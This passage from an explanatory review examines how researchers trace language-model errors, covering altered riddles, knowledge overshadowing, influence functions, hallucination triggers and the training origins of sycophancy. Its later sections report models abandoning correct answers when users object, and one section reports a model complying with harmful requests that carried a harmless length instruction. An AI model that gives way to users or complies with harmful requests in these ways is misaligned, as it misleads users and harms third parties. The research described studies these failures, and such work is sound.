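The researchers first used a form of input attribution, replacing either the distance or the phrase that gave the goal, such as "I need my car cleaned". Hiding or contradicting the distance moved every model towards driving. Changing the goal had smaller effects in inconsistent directions. On their own, these results might suggest that the models ignored the goal.

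A second test suggests otherwise. The researchers varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the car wash with a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. In every model, the two curves had a similar shape:

score for the car wash ≈ score for the coffee shop + a constant shift towards driving

The shift ranged from −2.0 to −10.1, so something about the car wash did count in favour of driving, but too weakly to change the answer at short distances. If, to use invented numbers, a nearby coffee shop scores 8 and the shift is −5, the car wash scores 3 and the model still recommends walking. The six failing models did not switch to driving until the distance reached a point between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, depending on the model. A model applying the rule that the car must be at the car wash would have chosen driving at every distance.

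These results fit the outweighed explanation, and they also show how deletion can mislead. When the researchers hid the goal, the prompt still mentioned a car wash, which by itself suggests that a car needs washing. That remaining clue probably made the goal look unimportant, as can happen when a prompt states the same claim twice.

The shift may not reflect reasoning about where the car has to be, because the word "car" could favour "drive" by simple association, and a car wash differs from a coffee shop in other ways. Even GPT-OSS-120B, the only model to answer correctly, did so mainly because it had little preference for walking. Its score was only 0.9 for a coffee shop 10 metres away, so an average shift of −2.5 was enough to make it choose driving.

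Li, Zhang and colleagues describe all their evidence as behavioural and suggest patching as a next step. There appears to be no published circuit study of altered riddles either, so there is very little direct evidence about what happens inside a model when it makes this mistake.

### Repairs that change the default

The same study shows why engineers should test a repair on both versions of a question. Its 100 scenarios come in pairs, like the riddles. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes a hidden condition and reverses the action that people prefer. The researchers measured

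selectivity = share choosing the cautious action when the condition applies − share choosing it when the condition doesn't apply

A model that always recommends driving gets every car-wash question right but has a selectivity of zero. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right action nearly 100% of the time when the condition applied, but it also chose the cautious action 18% of the time when the condition didn't apply, compared with about 10% for the human raters.

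The researchers tried three prompts meant to make models reason more carefully, each on four models. Only one of the twelve combinations improved selectivity by more than chance could easily explain, and the gain was just 0.041. On an earlier, less carefully matched set of questions, asking Llama 4 Scout to list the necessary conditions raised its overall score from 51.2% to 57.8%. All of the improvement came from questions where the hidden condition had been removed. On questions where the condition applied, the score fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

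Graders can make the same mistake as the models they grade. When GPT-5.4 received a marking guide that mentioned the hidden condition, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong on questions where the condition no longer applied. An engineer using such a grader could reject a repair that works.

### When common knowledge hides a rare condition

Other research explains similar errors by imbalances in the training data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, coined the term "knowledge overshadowing" for cases where one condition in a question hides another. Their later paper, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), gives the example of a model that names Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea, because "North Korea" overshadows "singer".

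The researchers studied pairs of statements that share most of their words but differ in one part and in the answer. One statement is common in the training data and the other is rare. They measured

relative hallucination rate = share of rare questions that get the common answer / share of common questions that get the common answer

If a model gives the common answer to 90% of the common questions and 45% of the rare ones, the rate is 0.5 (45/90). An altered riddle is an extreme case because the original appears widely online and the altered version probably doesn't appear at all.

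To control the balance exactly, the researchers trained models from scratch on artificial data, with the common statements 2 to 100 times as frequent as the rare ones. The rate rose in proportion to the logarithm of this ratio:

rate = constant × log(ratio / another constant)

Going from 5:1 to 10:1 therefore adds as much to the rate as going from 50:1 to 100:1. The rate followed the same kind of formula for relative length, the length of the whole question divided by that of its distinctive part. The singer example has seven tokens, one of them distinctive, so its relative length is 7. The plant riddle's relative length is 12, counted in words. If the formula applies to riddles, a one-word change should be easier to miss in a long riddle than in a short one. Researchers could check this with the 30 existing pairs, although the pairs also differ in the kind of change.

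Larger models showed more overshadowing in these experiments. This seems to conflict with Tan and colleagues' finding that larger Qwen3 models corrected most of the small model's errors on instructions. But Claude Opus 4.6 also did worse on the altered riddles than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (34.6% versus 57.4%), and it had memorised more of the originals. Larger models may be better at following instructions but also have more memorised answers to recall.

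The theory describes the error as a loss of information. When overshadowing is complete, the model behaves as if the prompt contained only the shared words, which fits the explanation that it did not register the distinguishing word. However, the proposed repair, CoDA, depends on that word having some effect. It masks words in the prompt, compares the model's predictions with and without them, and amplifies the influence of words the model underweighted.

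In a simplified version of the plant riddle with invented numbers, "fire" leads "plant" by 5 when "thrive" is masked and by 2 when it is visible, so the word reduces the lead by 3. Counting that reduction twice puts "plant" ahead by 1, and the model answers "plant". If masking "thrive" had made no difference, counting its effect twice would not change the answer.

CoDA improved results by 13.1% on MemoTrap, which asks models to give familiar sayings unfamiliar endings. This suggests that the information from at least some overshadowed words is outweighed rather than lost. Attribution by masking is part of this repair, because CoDA uses the measured influence directly to choose the next word.

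### The nearest circuit studies

Two papers examine related conflicts inside models. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) analyses how attention heads carry competing knowledge during overshadowing, and tries to reduce overshadowing by adjusting the number of connections in the circuit. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) studied Llama 3.1 8B on prompts that contradict a fact the model had learned. The logit lens showed almost no effect on either the learned answer or the prompt's answer in the first 15 layers, but clear competition between them after that.

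Ablating the heads that seemed to matter most had a weaker effect than this picture would suggest. The researchers suggest that the logit lens may have missed the specialised heads, or that Llama may spread the computation over more of them. If it is spread out, an engineer couldn't fix the error by switching off a few heads, although researchers could use that approach with the heads that carry a user's opinion.

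The old answer and the evidence from the prompt may come through different parts of the network. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that patching MLP layers in Qwen restored memorised benchmark answers more effectively than patching attention heads. In an altered riddle, MLP layers might supply "fire" while attention heads bring in the evidence from "thrive". This is only a guess, since none of these studies used a riddle with one changed word.

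### Linking wrong tokens to familiar phrases

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time*, tested whether a model's errors follow common patterns in its training data. They used OLMo 2 13B, an open model whose training text is searchable. For each token in the model's written reasoning, their method, STIM, takes the 20 candidates the model considered most likely and counts how often each one occurs in the training text alongside the relevant words:

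memorisation score = rank correlation between the candidates' probabilities and their counts

STIM calculates three scores for a token, one each for the words immediately before it, earlier parts of the answer and the prompt. For the last two, it uses input attribution to choose the five most influential words. A score near 1 means the model ranks the candidate tokens in the same order as their frequency in the training text. In one example, the model miscounted the fruit in a list and wrote "appearing 5 times". The scores were 0.81 for the preceding words, 0.24 for the earlier answer and 0.03 for the prompt, which suggests that the model continued a common phrase without counting.

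Across four tasks, including arithmetic and counting, the preceding words had the highest score for 44% to 67% of the wrong tokens. This doesn't show that those words caused the errors, because correct text also follows common phrases. To argue that they did, the researchers would have to compare these shares with those for correct tokens.

A comparison of whole steps is more convincing. Correct steps had higher memorisation scores than incorrect ones on ordinary problems, but lower scores on versions with unusual numbers or instructions. This matches the riddle results, where memorisation improved performance on the originals and reduced it on the altered versions.

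STIM's scores can help an engineer decide where to look first. In a faulty step, the token with the highest score was wrong about 30% of the time, roughly twice the rate for a randomly chosen token. GPT-4o decided which tokens were wrong, so those labels may contain errors. Li, Chen and colleagues did not change anything inside the model, so they have not tested whether a familiar association produced a particular mistake. Their method also can't show whether the model took account of a changed word before giving the familiar answer.

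### The case of 9.8 and 9.11

Asked which is bigger, 9.8 or 9.11, some models choose 9.11. That would be right for dates or Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:8. In the best-known attempt to debug this kind of error inside a model, the research lab Transluce investigated it in 2024 with Monitor, a tool that attaches plain-language descriptions to a model's neurons. Steinhardt's December 2024 talk, *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, presented Monitor as a way to understand puzzling behaviour. Transluce attributed the error to neurons related to dates and Bible verses, which the numbers activated, and reported that switching such neurons off helped the model answer correctly. This was an early example of using attribution to find an unwanted association and then removing it.

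A later study of the same question, Sandoval's *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025), points to the prompt's format instead. It found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct always answered wrongly when the prompt used the labels "Q:" and "A:", but always answered correctly in a simpler format. Copying whole layers from the correct run into the wrong one produced gibberish. Copying only the output of the attention heads at layer 10 corrected the answer, and copying it in the other direction introduced the error.

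This result is causal but narrow. Sandoval reports 1,000 successful trials out of 1,000, but the model always chose its most likely token, so repeating one prompt adds almost no evidence. Only two of five pairs of numbers produced the error, and the repair worked for just one of them. Sandoval also claims that even-numbered heads compare numbers and odd-numbered ones don't. This is hard to believe, because the numbering of heads is largely arbitrary, and the paper is inconsistent about whether one even-numbered head is enough or eight are necessary.

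Researchers could run a better test with existing materials. Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are open, scored 73.4% on the genuine riddles and 50.4% on the altered ones. They could take the pairs where it repeats the old answer, measure how much the altered word changes the gap, and patch that word's state at each layer. They would need to test any repair on both new riddles and the originals.

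## Can these failures be traced to training data?

Suppose researchers found the attention heads that cause Llama 3.3 70B to miss an altered word in a riddle. They would know how the model arrives at the original riddle's answer, but not how it learned to. The heads might have developed because the training text contains many copies of that riddle, because riddles of any kind nearly always have a trick, or because post-training rewarded confident answers. Each cause would require a different change to the data. An engineer who only switches off the heads will probably have to find similar ones in the next model, which can learn the same error from the same data.

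Tracing a failure to one stage of training helps only a little. Chen, Ying and colleagues found that post-training strengthened the attention heads that carry a user's opinion, but post-training can involve hundreds of thousands of examples.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how an output would change if one training example had counted slightly more. Koh and Liang adapted them from statistics to machine learning in 2017. The gradients in this method are slopes with respect to the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets, and not with respect to its input or internal activity. The calculation has three steps:

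1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the training example. Giving the example more weight pushes the parameters in the opposite direction, which lowers that loss.
2. Work out how far the parameters would move. The other examples resist the push, most strongly in directions where the total loss curves steeply. A matrix called the Hessian, H, records this curvature, and multiplying by its inverse converts the push into a movement.
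3. Multiply the movement by the gradient of the output, such as the gap between the wrong and right tokens.

Together, these steps give

influence = −(gradient of the gap) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the example's loss)

A positive value means that more weight on the example would favour the wrong token.

A model with one parameter shows how this works and where it goes wrong. Suppose the parameter is fitted to the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 by minimizing half the squared error, which sets it to their average, 4. The gradient of the loss on the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6 and the curvature is 1, so the parameter rises at a rate of 6 per unit of extra weight on that value. Removing the 10 reduces its weight by 1/5, so the parameter should fall by about 6/5 = 1.2, to 2.8. The average of the other four values is 2.5. The estimated fall is in the right direction but too small, because it extrapolates from a tiny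 change in weight to a complete removal.

Large models require much cruder approximations. For a model with 7 billion parameters, H has about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) points out that the method also assumes convexity, meaning roughly that the loss has a single valley. The paper lists several related methods that need less computation. TracIn drops the matrix and adds up how well the two gradients match at several points during training. TRAK compresses the gradients with random projections and combines the results from several models. LESS adapts the comparison of gradients to Adam, a common training algorithm. Even so, the paper puts the time to rank 378,341 training examples with LESS at 128 hours on an H100 chip, which costs about $320.

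Their own method takes 12 hours and about $30 because it compares internal states instead of gradients. It applies to preference training, where each example is a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response. They calculate

behaviour vector = average state over the new response − average state over the old response

example vector = average state over the preferred response − average state over the rejected response

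The old and new responses come from the model before and after preference training, but the earlier model processes all the texts. An example scores highly if its vector points in the same direction as the behaviour vector. The score measures similarity, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the example had any effect.

### Finding similar text

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training text of OLMo models for passages that match part of an answer word for word. A match shows that the text was available during training, but not that it influenced the answer. Suppose an OLMo model repeated Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistake and credited Andrej Karpathy with the ImageNet paper. The search would probably find the paper's title in many documents, because the paper is famous, but those matches might not show why the model credited Karpathy. A passage can also influence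 an answer without sharing any of its wording.

*HART* (Liang, 2026) searches for evidence about false passages in a model's answers, using 34,943 documents from Wikipedia and official websites rather than the model's training data. Its first result was suitable for 80% of the false passages from Qwen2.5-7B and 75% of those from Mistral-Small-24B. For the Karpathy mistake, it might find a page listing the paper's real authors. That would help someone correct the answer, but it wouldn't show where the mistake came from.

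HART also assigns each false passage an "error mechanism", and about 84% of the passages from both models fall under "fabrication heuristic". The classifier's only input is the passage and the words around it, so this label describes what the error looks like. Liang calls the process causal tracing, but it never changes the model, its prompt or its training data.

### Removing the examples and training again

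The decisive test is to remove or reweight the suspected examples, retrain the model from the same starting point, and measure the failure. Removing the same number of randomly chosen examples provides a control, since training on less data can itself change behaviour.

Xiao and Aranguri ran the removal test on OLMo 2 7B for a different failure. After preference training, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests when they came with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring examples, about 8% of the total, reduced harmful replies by 63%. Keeping those examples but swapping their preferred and rejected labels reduced harmful replies by 78%. Both results were better than those from LESS or an AI judge that ranked the examples.

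The training data contained visible mistakes that the method could find. Another model had graded the responses, and in some pairs it scored a response that complied with a harmful request above one that refused.

Some research groups can afford to repeat preference training, but they can rarely afford to repeat pretraining. OLMo-7B's pretraining text contains roughly 3 trillion tokens. The test is therefore much harder to run for errors that a model picks up in pretraining, which may include many invented facts and most memorised riddles. Outsiders can't run it at all on a closed model such as the one that invented Holmen's biography.

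### Invented facts and the words that accompany them

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, trace false statements to combinations of words that tend to trigger them. In one example, OLMo-7B has to name a successful singer born in New York, and the text already gives the first letters, "El". Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" makes the model more likely to write "Elton John", who composed songs for the film but was not born in New York. They define the strength of such a link as

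association = log(chance of the false phrase when the trigger words are present / its chance overall)

If "Elton John" appears in 2% of all outputs but in 40% of outputs for prompts containing the trigger words, the association is ln(20) ≈ 3.

To find the trigger, their software makes 512 variations of the prompt by replacing random words, then searches for the combination of words that best predicts the false phrase. They tested each combination by keeping it and filling the rest of the prompt with other text. When half the original prompt was kept, the words their method chose reproduced the false phrase 42.5% of the time in OLMo-7B, compared with 27.5% for those chosen by the best existing attribution method. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 46.5% and 19.8%. These results are strong, and a trigger that works in many contexts is more useful to an engineer than a map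 of which words mattered in one prompt.

The evidence for a link to training data is weaker. For each trigger, Sun and colleagues took the documents in OLMo-7B's training text that contained the trigger words and calculated the share that also contained the false phrase. This share correlated at 0.72 with how often the trigger led the model to produce the phrase. But the comparison doesn't adjust for how common the phrase is. A very common phrase will appear in many documents whatever the trigger, and a model may also write it often whatever the prompt. Sun and colleagues also didn't retrain the model without these documents, so the correlation can't show that the documents caused the error.

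### Teaching new facts can disrupt old ones

Fine-tuning is easier to test. In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) fine-tuned three models on question-and-answer pairs, using seven training sets of equal size in which the share of facts new to the model ranged from 0% to 100%. Accuracy on other questions fell as that share rose, and it fell further with longer training. Gekhman and colleagues found a similar effect in Google's PaLM 2-M in 2024.

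Nobody had trained the models to decline to answer, so nearly all of the lost accuracy took the form of fluent false answers. The table shows accuracy on the questions used to choose features, and its last two columns show accuracy after the longest training.

| Model | Trained on known facts only | Trained on unknown facts only | Unknown facts only, after steering the best single feature |
|---|---|---|---|
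| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.3% | 17.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36.0% | 19.1% | 22.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.9% | 15.7% | 21.9% |

This test does involve retraining, but it measures the effect of a type of data rather than of specific examples. Because the sets were the same size, each added unknown fact also removed a known one, so some of the drop could come from less practice at recalling familiar facts.

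The last column shows whether the lost knowledge was still in the model. Dimakopoulos and colleagues looked for SAE features whose activity rose or fell steadily with the share of unknown facts, then turned them up or down one at a time. Adjusting the best feature recovered between a fifth and two fifths of the lost accuracy. Adjusting features that hadn't changed during training mostly reduced accuracy. Depending on the feature, the model trained on known facts also got 72% to 87% of the recovered answers right, which suggests that the model trained with unknown facts had partly lost access to these facts but still contained them.

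Some of the recovery may come from the model naming plausible countries more often, rather than from restored memories. Many of the gains came on questions about countries and capitals, and one of the best Llama features responds to geographic locations, so turning it up could have this effect. The best settings also pushed the features well beyond their levels in the more accurate model, so Dimakopoulos and colleagues don't claim to have found the mechanism of forgetting. An engineer could avoid much of the damage more simply by leaving facts that are new to the model out of the training data, or by stopping training early.

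### Do people's preferences make models sycophantic?

A common explanation for sycophancy is that people reward it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analysed human preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Training on such data could teach a model to agree with users, but the finding doesn't show how much of a model's sycophancy comes from such training.

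Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that most sycophancy arises before preference training. They ran three sycophancy tests on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at each main stage of training. In all nine combinations of model and test, the score before preference training was at least 92% of the score after it. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

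To find the datasets responsible, they also extracted a direction for sycophancy from each finished model and measured how far that model's training examples pointed along it. In SmolLM3, preference data scored about the same as the example answers used in earlier fine-tuning. It scored slightly higher in one of the other two models and slightly lower in the other. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for every model came from fine-tuning.

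These scores are doubtful evidence of what taught the models to agree with users. Pretraining text scored lowest in SmolLM3 and OLMo 3, yet both base models already sided with the user's stated opinion more than 71% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. The highest-scoring datasets often described named people and used words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the direction may partly detect a cheerful tone. Yang and colleagues call the scores suggestive, not proof of cause, and did not retrain a model without those datasets.

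### A cause spread over the whole dataset

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, did retrain. They took 1,000 questions that OLMo-3-7B could answer and challenged its answers with objections such as "Are you sure?" The model abandoned 12% of its correct answers before preference training and 32% afterwards.

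The preference data contained almost nothing that looked like the cause. Only 4% of the roughly 260,000 examples had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in only 11 examples. An AI judge found agreement with the user's position in 5.9% of preferred responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When just one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, that response was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

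The difference came from which models had written the responses. In about half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred response and Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. Swapping the labels, so that the smaller model's responses were preferred, produced a rate of 0.6%. The prompts and responses were the same in both runs, so the labels caused the gap in sycophancy.

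In 15 further runs with other pairs of models as writers, the relative sycophancy of the two writers explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's sycophancy. Larger models also tended to be more sycophantic, so differences in size or ability could explain some of this. Swapping the labels would train the model to imitate a much weaker one, so it isn't a sensible repair. Blank and colleagues suggest choosing writers with similar levels of sycophancy.

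They then used the method from Xiao and Aranguri to find the responsible examples. Removing up to 60,000 of them and retraining did not reduce sycophancy. This may be partly because they changed the method. They ran the new responses through the model from after preference training, whereas Xiao and Aranguri got better results by running both old and new responses through the model from before that training.

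A better ranking probably wouldn't have helped much, because about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect, and removing 60,000 of the 260,000 pairs still leaves about 200,000. If all the pairs contributed equally to the 20-point rise, each would account for less than 0.0001 points. An influence function could therefore correctly give every pair a score near zero, even though the dataset as a whole caused the change.

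The two studies appear to disagree about OLMo 3. Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised the rate at which it abandoned correct answers by only 3.3 points, from 60.5% to 63.8%. Their test used rebuttals that escalated to arguments and citations, while Blank and colleagues mainly used bare objections. This difference could help explain the disagreement, since Yao and colleagues found that models mostly start giving in to bare objections after post-training. But when Blank and colleagues also tried objections that named a wrong answer, the models' sycophancy ranking stayed roughly the same, so the wording may not explain everything. For Tülu 3, both studies found that the original preference training slightly reduced this kind of sycophancy.

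### Familiar questions and familiar sources

The most suggestive example of over-eager pattern matching comes from Sun and colleagues, who asked GPT-4o to summarise a paper given only its web address. GPT-4o instead described the famous paper that introduced the Adam training algorithm. Their method traced the answer to fragments of the address. GPT-4o still named the Adam paper when they placed similar addresses after random characters or a sentence about a cat in a garden. It seems to have recognised the form of the address and supplied a well-known paper to go with it. Sun and colleagues could not look for the source of this association because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's training data.

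Two studies link such errors to common phrases in OLMo 2's training data and to memorised riddles, but the evidence is only correlational because neither retrained a model without the familiar text. The knowledge-overshadowing experiments did control the training data, but with artificial statements. They show that imbalanced training data can cause this kind of error, but not that it caused any particular wrong answer from a commercial model.

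Researchers could test whether memorisation causes the riddle errors without repeating pretraining, by adding text instead of removing it. They could write new riddles, fine-tune copies of one model on 1, 10 or 100 repetitions of each, and then test each copy on altered versions. If the copies trained on more repetitions gave the original answer more often, memorisation would be a cause of the error. If the number of repetitions made no difference, the riddle format would become a more likely explanation.
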